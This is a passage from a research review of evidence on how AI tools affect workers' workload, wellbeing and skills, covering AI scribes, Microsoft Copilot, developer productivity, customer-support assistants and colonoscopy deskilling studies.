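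*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) followed 79 clinicians in Hawaii for three months and shows that perceptions of workload can differ greatly from logged time. The share who said they spent at least eight hours a week on records outside clinic hours fell from 32% to 8%. Yet among heavy users, who had the most to gain, logged time outside normal hours fell by only 3.6 minutes a day, which could easily have been chance. Their total time on notes fell by 13.6 minutes a day. Across all 79 clinicians, the average rating of how rushed they felt fell from 14.6 to 6.1 on a 20-point scale. The share with symptoms of burnout fell from 59.5% to 50.6%, but the change was not statistically significant.

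Doctors can overestimate how much time a scribe saves them, and they may overestimate the relief too. But feeling less rushed is part of wellbeing, even if they save little time. The benefit in the Wisconsin trial showed no clear sign of fading, which makes brief enthusiasm a less likely explanation. The evidence is consistent with a mixture of real mental relief and expectation, but questionnaires alone cannot show how much each contributes. Records of sick leave and resignations would help, because they don't depend on how doctors describe their feelings.

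Missing answers are a less likely explanation for the trial results. Clinicians in the Wisconsin trial completed 99.7% of their surveys. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reports that dropout in the UCLA trial was below 5%.

### Larger effects in weaker studies

Some of the best-known figures on AI scribes come from surveys taken before and after the tools were introduced, with no control group. You and colleagues (2025) surveyed clinicians at Mass General Brigham in Boston and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Burnout at Mass General Brigham fell by 21.2 percentage points, according to the medical news site RheumNow. At Emory, the share who said that documentation had a positive effect on their wellbeing rose from 1.6% to 32.3%, according to the medical reference service epocrates. The Emory question was about documentation,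 so the increase doesn't show how burnout changed there.

Accounts of the response rates to these surveys conflict. RheumNow calls the rates at both centres relatively low, while Gong and colleagues list 62% for the study. Even a 62% response rate could distort the results substantially. Suppose that 50 out of 100 clinicians are burned out both before and after they start using an AI scribe. If everyone answers the first survey, but only 20 of the burned-out clinicians and 40 of the others answer the second, measured burnout falls from 50% to 33% with no change in the actual rate.

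Other studies have similar gaps. In *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 93 of 181 clinicians at the University of Kansas Medical Center answered the survey before the scribe was introduced, and 99 of 133 answered afterwards. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (Olson, Meeker and colleagues, 2025) found that burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days across six US health systems. Thirty days is a short time to judge burnout. Several of the researchers also had ties to Abridge, which makes the scribe, according to HealthDay's *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribe Linked to Reduction in Burnout*.

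Gong and colleagues combined results from several of these studies in a meta-analysis. Their review covers 21 studies of AI in health care with 2,885 participants, including 13 studies of scribes. Exhaustion fell by an average of 0.35 points (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.58), and the odds of burnout roughly halved. The prediction interval for exhaustion, which estimates the range of effects to expect in a new setting, ran from a fall of 1.03 points to a rise of 0.33, so a hospital that introduces a scribe may not see any improvement.

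Each average combines only three studies. The exhaustion figure includes the UCLA and Wisconsin trials, but its third study tested AI replies to patients' messages, not a scribe. The burnout figure comes entirely from before-and-after studies, including those by You and Olson, so it has the same weaknesses. Gong and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as moderate for scribes reducing mental workload and low for burnout.

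Other kinds of medical AI in the same review did not bring the same relief. When radiologists in Germany used AI to help read prostate scans, reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes and their workload scores did not improve. In a US children's hospital, an AI system that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, raised staff workload from 43 to 57 on a common scale. Unlike a scribe, which takes over a task that doctors already had, these systems gave them something extra to examine.

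### Mistakes and the work of checking

AI scribes still make mistakes that matter for patients. Physicians in the UCLA trial said they found clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", mostly omissions and wrong pronouns, and there was one mild safety incident. In Hawaii, clinicians rated 494 notes and gave 87% of them one of the top two scores for accuracy. They added 21% of the notes to the record unedited, while 8% needed changes to more than half of the text.

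A clinician may leave a note unedited because it is correct or because they missed an error. Self-reported error rates cannot distinguish the two, and a fluent draft with one missing symptom is easy to approve. In Wisconsin, researchers scored 7,966 notes for quality, and the notes averaged 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy and 3.97 for how well they drew information together. Professional coders also rated how well notes matched the diagnoses billed, and AI-assisted notes scored 6.87 out of 10, against 5.94 for notes that clinicians wrote themselves. AI-assisted notes can therefore match billed diagnoses better than ordinary notes do and still contain errors that someone needs to catch.

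Sucharitrak argues that AI often moves work from writing to checking, and may pass some of it from doctors to nurses and assistants. This is plausible and close to Bainbridge's argument about people who supervise machines. But none of the studies that Gong and colleagues reviewed measured the burden of checking with a validated questionnaire. The trials show that doctors benefited overall over a few months, but not what happened to colleagues who had no scribe.

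Averages also do not show that the tool did not help some people much. Wolfe and Welsh describe a study of 46 clinicians who spent 20% less time on notes and 30% less time working after hours. Even so, those who would recommend the scribe did not outnumber those who would not. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology*, one clinician reported saving 15 minutes a day, while another called the tool "Far less time-saving than I had anticipated."

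### Where the saved time went

Employers could fill any time that scribes save with more appointments, which might cancel out the relief. Olson and colleagues found that clinicians with a scribe were more willing to add urgent patients to their schedules. Rotenstein and colleagues examined whether visits increased, using records from 8,581 clinicians at five US academic medical centres between 2023 and 2025, of whom 1,809 had received access to a scribe. Clinicians at four of the centres chose whether to have one, so the researchers used difference-in-differences to compare clinicians who had access with colleagues who did not.

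For every eight hours of scheduled patient time, adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on notes and 13.4 fewer minutes in the record system overall. They may have used some of the time saved on notes to answer messages or review test results. They also saw 0.49 more patients a week, an increase of 1.7%. Those who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes on notes and saw one more patient a week. Time in the record system outside working hours did not change significantly in the main analysis.

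Extra visits probably took up only part of the time saved. A clinician with 24 scheduled patient hours a week would save 48 minutes on notes, and half of an extra 30-minute visit would take 15 of those minutes. Rotenstein and colleagues did not track how clinicians spent the rest and did not measure burnout. Rebecca Mishuris, the study's senior author, said in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that such modest savings were unlikely to fully explain the falls in burnout that earlier studies found.

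None of the five centres required clinicians to book more patients in return for a scribe. Employers left the choice largely to clinicians, so the small increase in visits can't be used to predict what would happen if a clinic raised its targets. A clinic that put more pressure on clinicians might see both more visits and less relief.

Wolfe and Welsh report a somewhat larger rise of 0.80 visits a week in a study of 1,565 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Billing rose by about $3,044 a year per physician, though UCSF notes that it is unclear how much of this came from additional care and how much from changes in coding. UCSF was also one of the five centres in the larger study, so the two studies may share some clinicians. Mass General Research Institute's *Ambient AI Scribes and Human Scribes Reduce Emergency Physician Documentation Burden* describes a review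 of more than 198,000 emergency department visits. AI scribes cut the typical time per note by 1.6 minutes, compared with 3.3 minutes for human scribes, but did not increase hourly productivity.

After the trial, UW Health extended the AI scribe to 556 clinicians, while the number using virtual scribes, the service it had previously paid for, fell from 250 to 35. Afshar and Baumann put the saving at $4.4 million. Virtual scribes are usually people who write notes remotely, so the tool that reduced clinicians' paperwork probably also left these scribes with less work.

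## Experiments with AI in office, support and software work

An AI scribe takes over a single task, and patient-record software logs how long that task takes. Office jobs are harder to study because they mix dozens of tasks, many of which leave no record. Most experiments outside medicine therefore measure output, such as how fast people write a memo or how many customers they help. In the studies that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed, AI raised productivity by about 20% to 60% in controlled trials and by 15% to 30% in field experiments. Over 70% of the experimental studies used simple, well-defined tasks, so the gains may not carry over to complex or loosely defined work. A few experiments also recorded hours, emotions, motivation or staff turnover, which are more directly related to wellbeing.

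### Email, meetings and work outside hours

In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside Microsoft's email, meeting and document software. It can summarise a long email chain, draft a reply or list the follow-up tasks from a meeting. The experiment ran between September 2023 and October 2024 with 7,137 workers in 66 large firms. A random half received Copilot. For six months, Microsoft's software logged both groups' activity but not the content of their work. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

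Workers who received Copilot did not have to use it. About 10% never opened it, and the median worker used it in 39% of weeks. The researchers therefore estimated both the effect of having access and the effect of regular use, which they defined as using Copilot in at least half of the weeks.

| Hours per week | Average before | Effect of access | Effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 11.65 | −1.29 | −3.56 |
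| Email outside working hours | 2.19 | −0.30 | −0.83 |
| Working time in blocks of 30 minutes or more without email | 26.18 | +1.44 | +3.96 |
| Video meetings | 5.22 | +0.08 (not significant) | +0.19 (not significant) |
| Work in Word | 1.63 | +0.11 (not significant) | +0.24 (not significant) |

The figures for regular use depend on the extra assumption that Copilot changed nothing for people who used it less often. Access made regular use about 36 percentage points more common, and the method essentially divides the estimated effect of access by that share, so 1.29 hours becomes about 3.6. If occasional users also saved time, the estimate for regular users is too high, so the estimated effect of access is more reliable.

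Access to Copilot reduced the time people spent on email outside working hours by 18 minutes a week, from an average of 2 hours 11 minutes. This is the result most closely related to wellbeing, but the logs don't show whether people rested or did other work in that time, and they don't measure stress.

The software counted emails opened within 15 minutes of each other as one continuous session, so a worker who glanced at her inbox every ten minutes could appear to spend the whole morning on email. Copilot users dealt with their email in fewer sessions, so part of the measured saving may come from fewer interruptions rather than less reading and writing. Fewer interruptions could still make the day calmer, although a block without email might equally contain a meeting or a coffee break.

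People with Copilot replied to about as many conversations as before and completed no more documents. They used Copilot most often in meetings, but spent just as long in them. In the companion report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), meeting time rose significantly at some firms and fell significantly at an equal number.

Dillon and colleagues suggest that people changed the parts of their work they could change alone. Workers can reorganise their own inboxes, but shortening a meeting requires everyone else to agree, and the median worker in the trial had only one close colleague with Copilot. The effects were not clearly different in teams where more people had it, but even in those teams only 37% of close colleagues had it on average. The trial therefore measures the effects of giving an assistant to a few people, before their employer has reorganised the work or raised anyone's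 targets.

### Feeling faster and being faster

Software logs are useful because people can misjudge how much time AI saves them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, showed how large the error can be. Their team at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 software developers who had contributed to the open-source projects in the study for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, which took two hours on average. The researchers randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI for. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude models.

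Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Before starting, they had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts also predicted time savings, with economists expecting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 minutes with it. A developer who thinks AI saved 20% of her time must believe the task would have taken 149 minutes without it. She can sincerely believe this because she never does the same task both ways. Even the trial's time measurements came from the developers, who reported their hours after each task. The researchers found the slowdown by averaging these reports, but no developer could see it from a single task.

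Such an error could add to people's workload. A manager who believed the 20% figure might expect the team to complete 25% more tasks in the same hours. Since tasks actually took 19% longer, the work planned for a 40-hour week would then take almost 60 hours. Estimates from staff surveys, including several government evaluations of Copilot, could be wrong in the same way. A task may feel easier without being quicker, as with the doctors who used DAX at UCLA, who reported less strain but saved no detectable time.

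The 19% slowdown comes from a narrow setting. The developers knew their code extremely well, their projects averaged more than a million lines, and reviewers held contributions to high standards. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed, many of them specific to this setting. They also cautioned that later AI models might speed up the same developers.

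METR's later results, from a round that began in August 2025, point that way. It described them in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Developers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, although both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have saved no time. METR thought the true savings were probably larger, because many developers kept tasks out of the experiment if they did not want to do them without AI. The slowdown of early 2025 is therefore a poor guide to current tools, but it is still a good reason to check what people say about their own speed. The developers' reluctance to give up AI, even for a paid experiment, also suggests that working without it had become unpleasant.

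### How people feel while they use AI

The most detailed experiment on emotions at work took place at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company. For *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) asked employees to spend a day developing ideas for real products in their own business units, such as baby care or grooming. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with a colleague, and with or without an AI tool based on GPT-4. Each pair combined someone from research and development with someone from the commercial side. The published analysis covers 791 people.

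Participants rated their enthusiasm, energy, excitement, anxiety, frustration and distress before and after the task. Independent experts rated the proposals without knowing who had used AI. The table shows how each group differed, in standard deviations, from people who worked alone without AI.

| Group | Quality of proposal | Change in positive emotions | Change in negative emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
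| Pair without AI | +0.24 | +0.27 | +0.14 (not significant) |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | +0.46 | −0.23 |
| Pair with AI | +0.39 | +0.64 | −0.24 |

An effect of 0.46 SD is fairly large. If the scores follow a bell curve, the typical person working alone with AI had a better change in mood than about 68% of those working alone without it. The fall in negative emotions is less certain because, for pairs with AI, it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for seniority, experience, gender and earlier AI use.

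Some features of the day may have exaggerated the benefit. Employees had enrolled to learn about generative AI, so those who spent the day without it may have been disappointed. The researchers did not tell participants that other groups existed. They took the first emotional ratings after assigning people to groups, which should have captured any immediate disappointment but not any that grew during the day. Only the AI groups received an hour of training in how to use the tool, and its novelty may have excited them. Procter & Gamble also gave money to the Harvard institute involved in the research.

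The experiment shows that AI doesn't have to make a demanding creative task more stressful, at least for a day. It can't show that a chatbot replaces the company of a longtime colleague, because most pairs barely knew each other and met by video.

People with AI were also less confident in their work, even though experts rated it more highly. They were 9.2 percentage points less likely to expect their proposal to rank in the top tenth. The METR developers overestimated AI's effect on their speed, but these employees seem to have underestimated the quality of their AI-assisted work, possibly because they didn't feel the ideas were fully theirs. In many of the final proposals, the AI wrote more than three quarters of the sentences.

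An earlier experiment found a similar mix of enjoyment and worry. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals short writing tasks from their own occupations, and let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT for the second task. Those with ChatGPT took about 40% less time and enjoyed the work more. They also became both more excited and more worried about AI, but these feelings faded. Asking workers only whether they were satisfied would miss such worry.

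### Why the next task may feel duller

Most people who use AI at work still do many tasks without it. *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* (Braun, 2025) describes four experiments by Suqing Wu and colleagues, published in *Scientific Reports*, on the effects of switching from AI to working alone. About 3,500 participants did tasks such as writing a Facebook post, an email or a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and worked alone on the second, while others did both alone. After the switch, the ChatGPT users reported 11% less intrinsic motivation (interest in the work for its own sake) and 20% more boredom.

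These percentages are difficult to compare with other results because they depend on where the scale starts. A fall from 5.00 to 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7 is 11%. On a scale from 0 to 6, the same change would be a fall from 4.00 to 3.45, or 14%. Two tasks in a row also cannot show whether people recover after lunch or grow more bored over a year.

Suppose the insurance caseworker uses AI to write a difficult refusal and then has to summarise a phone call herself. The summary might feel tedious because the letter was so easy. In that case, any unusually easy task could make the next one feel duller, with or without AI. Alternatively, she might have lost interest in the letter because she felt so little in charge of it, and carried that detachment into the summary. The researchers favour this second explanation, according to Braun. If it is right, the caseworker should stay more interested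 when she decides what the letter will argue and leaves only the wording to AI.

Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, tested how much control matters during the AI-assisted task itself. They asked 285 students to write a 1,000-word story alone, and another the next day with ChatGPT. They randomly assigned each student to one of three ways of working:

- The AI produced the idea, outline, draft and edits, and the student could only approve or reject them.
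- The student produced the idea and outline, and the AI did the drafting and editing.
- The student and the AI worked together throughout.

Students who only approved or rejected the AI's work were the least satisfied. Their stories also improved less, or worsened more, than those of students who worked with the AI throughout. All three groups took about the same time. This fits Karasek's prediction that people fare better when they have more say over their work. However, the rules were artificially strict, because students who approved or rejected the AI's work could not suggest any ideas. The students also used ChatGPT 3.5, an early model, and Hosanagar and Ahn did not test how students felt about a later task without AI.

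An AI tool can therefore improve a task and still make the working day worse. The caseworker might enjoy the letters more but find everything else more tedious, and a survey with questions only about the tool would not detect this. Braun reports that Wu and colleagues advise employers to alternate AI-assisted and unaided tasks. That advice is hard to reconcile with their own results, because boredom rose when people switched back to working without AI. Alternating might still be worthwhile if it preserves skill, but employers would have to weigh that benefit against the loss of motivation.

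*Workplace AI Usage, Intrinsic Motivation, and Job Burnout* surveyed employees twice and found that those who used AI more tended to have lower intrinsic motivation, which in turn was associated with more burnout later. The laboratory experiments found effects in the same direction. But the employees weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so those in less interesting jobs may simply have used it more.

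One much-cited finding on satisfaction should not count as evidence. In 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported that an AI tool had made scientists at a materials company more productive but less satisfied. In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings. Some papers written before then still cite it, including Dillon and colleagues' paper.

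### Customer support with AI suggestions

Studies of customer support can follow real work for longer than a one-day experiment. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 people who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company, most of them in the Philippines. An assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-3 suggested replies, which the worker could send, edit or ignore. The company introduced it gradually, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, because it had a limited budget and only two trainers. Colleagues in the same team therefore started at different times, so the researchers could compare changes among workers who had the assistant with changes among those who did not yet have it, a method called difference-in-differences.

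Managers chose who started first, so this was not a randomised trial. The company had randomised access in an earlier pilot with about 50 workers, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no information on the workers in its control group. They instead compared the pilot's users with everyone who did not yet have the tool, and found similar productivity gains.

With the assistant, workers solved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled did not become measurably more productive. Newcomers gained the most, and after two months with AI they performed as well as people who had worked without it for more than six months. The assistant had learned largely from the chats of top performers, so beginners could pick up their methods from it, but it was of little help to the top performers. With the tool, top performers solved a slightly smaller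 share of problems, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, also found signs that AI can disrupt the workflow of the best support workers.

Some of the extra output came from workers handling more customers at once. Before AI, the average chat lasted 43 minutes and workers took about 2.4 chats an hour, so they had roughly 1.7 conversations open at a time. With AI, chats were 3.7 minutes shorter and workers took 0.37 more per hour, which raised the number of open conversations to about 1.8. The increase is small, but handling more conversations at once can be a form of work intensification. Whether it was tiring depends on how much easier the AI's suggestions made each conversation, which the records do not measure.

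These workers also had a reason to use the time they saved to do more work. Managers estimated that bonuses for meeting targets made up 20% to 40% of take-home pay. They thought AI had probably raised those bonuses, but warned that companies commonly raise the targets when too many people meet them. If that happened, workers would have to keep up the faster pace just to earn what they did before.

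Customers became friendlier. The tone of their messages, which a language model scored from −1 to 1, improved by 0.18 points, or half a standard deviation. Requests to speak to a manager, previously made in about 6% of chats, fell by nearly a quarter. The assistant's developers had trained it to favour empathetic replies, which may explain part of the change. The researchers didn't ask workers whether the job became more bearable, but it probably did, because angry customers are a major source of stress in this work.

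Among workers with less than six months in the job, the rate of leaving was also about 10 percentage points lower with AI, compared with a usual rate of 25%. The evidence for this is weaker than for the productivity finding. Each person leaves only once, so the researchers could not compare the same worker before and after getting the assistant. Managers may also have given the assistant to people they expected to stay.

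### Supervising an AI agent

In that study, the assistant wrote suggestions and a person spoke to the customer. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied an AI agent that speaks to the customer while a person supervises. Their experiment in August 2024 at Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site, covered 647 support workers and 680,676 chats. For 17 days, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised an agent that handled certain standard problems, while answering all other customers themselves. The other 345 workers handled every chat without the agent.

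Supervisors could take over a chat whenever they wanted. An algorithm also handed chats over when the agent could not solve the problem or when the customer became frustrated. Customers gave substantially lower ratings to chats that the agent was eligible to handle than to the same kind of chat handled by workers in the control group.

Supervisors could usually keep up the quality of a chat when the agent had met a technical problem it couldn't solve, but they were less successful when the customer was already upset. In those chats, they sent fewer messages, asked for less information and proposed fewer solutions. Pay doesn't obviously explain the difference, because supervisors were paid the same for both kinds of chat. They may have been avoiding an unpleasant conversation, or they may have judged that they could no longer help the customer.

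Chats went better when supervisors stepped in on their own initiative, before the customer's mood worsened. Wang and colleagues take this as a reason to intervene early. However, the experiment randomly assigned workers but not the timing of interventions, so supervisors may have stepped into chats that were already more likely to go well.

The agent also reduced how often workers switched away from the customers they were helping themselves, and how much time they spent away from them. The agent's own chats made up less than a tenth of the total, though, and a worker who supervised an agent all day might have a very different experience. Wang and colleagues suggest that such a specialised role could drain people emotionally and erode their skills, but their experiment did not test this.

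The two support tools may therefore affect strain in opposite ways. The software company's assistant seems to have prevented some anger by helping workers reply better, while Taobao's agent handed workers customers it had already annoyed. In the job demands-resources model, the first would be a resource and the second an added demand, even though both tools shortened the average chat. Chat records show what the supervisors did but not how exhausted they were after a shift, so this difference in strain remains a plausible inference.

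### What support workers retained when the assistant failed

The software company's assistant sometimes had outages lasting from a few minutes to a few hours. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these outages to check whether workers had learned from its suggestions or only come to depend on them. If workers had become dependent, they should have been slower during an outage than before they had the tool.

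When the AI assistant broke down, workers still finished chats roughly 15% to 25% faster than they had before they started using it. The improvement was small among people who had used the assistant for only a month and clear among those who had used it for three months or more. It also appeared only among workers who had followed many of the assistant's suggestions from the start. Those who had usually ignored it were no faster during breakdowns, even after months of access.

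This pattern suggests that people learned by trying the suggestions and seeing how customers responded. Before AI, they had relied on brief weekly coaching from managers who could review only a few of their chats. The assistant showed them a possible reply when they needed one, and they still had to decide whether to use it.

The size of the effect is doubtful, however. The assistant shortened chats by only about 10% to 15% when it was working, and it is hard to see why losing it would make people even faster. Breakdowns were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and the chats during them may have been easier than usual. Some workers may also have finished sooner because they gave less thorough answers, which the researchers could not check because they had no record of whether individual chats solved the customer's problem.

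The result is evidence against rapid deskilling among support workers who read and choose each reply. It does not rule out a slower loss of skill, because the longest breakdowns lasted hours and the workers had used AI for months rather than years. It also does not show what happens when AI does the whole task, as in some of the experiments that test programmers' skills after they have worked with it.

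## Tests of skill after people have worked with AI

The outages at the software company tested support workers' skills by accident, for a few hours at a time. A study designed to measure deskilling would track how well experienced people work without AI over months of using it, and compare any change with the change in similar people who never used it.

Suppose the insurer gives its assistant to caseworkers in Leeds but not in York. Both groups write two difficult letters unaided, one at the start and one a year later, and an assessor marks them out of 100. The Leeds average falls from 80 to 74, and York's from 78 to 76, perhaps because the second letter was harder. Subtracting York's fall from Leeds's gives a difference-in-differences estimate of 4 points for the loss of skill. The letters that Leeds staff write with the assistant might average 88, so a manager who saw only those would think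 the staff had improved.

Two studies found gaps between how well people do with AI and how well they do without it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that Strömberg and colleagues (2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months and estimated that adopting AI raised their homework scores but lowered their closed-book exam scores. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people's scores while using AI overestimated how well they did alone afterwards.

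### Colonoscopy in Poland

The best-known evidence of deskilling at work comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI software can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

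In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. As part of a trial, the software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The same doctors therefore still did some procedures without it, and the researchers compared these with procedures from the three months before AI was introduced.

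The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average. Before AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures, or 28.4%. After it was introduced, they found them in 145 of 648 procedures done without it, or 22.4%. The fall of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

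Differences between the patients explain little of the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower detection, but more of them were men, who have more adenomas. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

Workload is a more serious rival explanation. The number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382 because Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022 and the centres used the freed capacity for more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have inspected each bowel more quickly, but the researchers couldn't check this because they had no data on inspection times. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that the falls may partly reflect a return to normal after an unusually good period.

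Detection was also lower when the doctors had AI. They found adenomas in 25.3% of those procedures, compared with 28.4% before the software was introduced, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. A heavier workload could explain lower detection both with and without AI, and so could a loss of vigilance that the software only partly made up for. Data from similar centres that never introduced AI could have helped to separate these explanations, but the study included no such centres.

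Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost an ability. Three months is a short time to forget something practised for decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. In an earlier experiment they cite, doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI, perhaps because they were waiting for the software to mark something. A habit like that might fade within weeks of switching the software off, without the retraining that a lost ability would need.

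Several doctors and researchers responded in the same journal. The Polish team replied, describing the work as "hypothesis-generating" and calling for trials with proper control groups. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, came closest to replicating the Polish study. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Before the study, seven of the doctors had done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies and the other six had done more. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres,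 so the Norwegian rates in the table cannot be compared directly with the Polish ones.

| Doctors | Unaided, before AI | With AI | Unaided, after AI arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (AI removed) |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (AI removed) |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but neither group became measurably better or worse at finding them without AI. The less experienced group's unaided rate was higher at the end than at the start, but the difference almost disappears after accounting for which doctor did each procedure. The four doctors with the highest initial rates did 56% of that group's procedures in the first phase and 88% in the last.

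The result is reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish one. The confidence interval for experienced doctors runs from a fall of roughly 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2, so it includes a fall nearly as large as the one in the Polish study. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, and may never have relied on it much. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the doctors in their own study had stopped. Both results could be right if AI makes doctors less watchful only while they are used to having it.

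The Norwegian study also lacked a comparison group of similar doctors who never used AI. This matters most for the less experienced doctors, who were tested well over a year apart on average and might have been expected to improve with practice. The study cannot show whether AI hindered their learning.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, followed doctors at a hospital in Yokohama, Japan, from 2021 to 2023, with AI in half of the examination rooms. Detection rates in the rooms without AI did not decline. Doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve in those rooms, while the others showed no clear change. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this the first robust evidence against deskilling, but notes that the research team included developers of the software and that the study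 covered only one hospital. The editorial also wrongly says that the decline in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced doctors, when all the doctors in that study were highly experienced.

The three studies make a large and lasting loss of detection skill unlikely, at least over a few years. They do not show whether doctors who alternate between working with and without AI do worse on the days without it.

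### Learning a new programming tool

The effect on people who are still learning is easier to test because researchers can randomly decide who practises with AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026) did this with 52 software developers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. Tamkin works for the AI company Anthropic, where Shen did the research on a fellowship.

The developers all used the programming language Python regularly but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and all of them could search the web. Half also had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

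Developers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points, or 0.74 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the typical developer who worked without AI did better than about 77% of those who had it. Anthropic's summary of the experiment gives averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance. However, four people ran out of time on the second task, all of them working without AI.

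The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding and fixing errors. Developers without AI typically ran into three errors during the tasks, while those with AI ran into one, and more of the errors made without AI involved concepts on the quiz. Shen and Tamkin think the developers without AI learned how Trio works by solving these problems themselves. Typing out the AI's code instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference to scores, so time spent typing probably doesn't explain the gap.

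Screen recordings showed that people used the assistant in very different ways:

| How the developer used AI | Developers | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
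| Started with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it repeatedly check and fix the code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The twelve developers in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as people without AI, while the other twelve averaged 33%. This suggests that using AI does not have to prevent learning. But the developers chose how to use it, and those who asked about concepts may have scored higher because they were more curious or capable to begin with. The groups are also tiny. The 86% average comes from two people, so it means little. A better test would randomly assign developers to ask for explanations or for finished code.

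These developers failed to acquire a new skill rather than losing one they already had. The experiment lasted about an hour and the quiz came straight after the tasks, so some of the gap might close as people keep using Trio at work. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents to reduce learning further because agents require even less of the user, but did not test this.

### When AI helps people learn

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite effect. They gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen half could use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, those who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they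 wrote better essays unaided. They had spent a little less of their time writing and more reading and looking things up.

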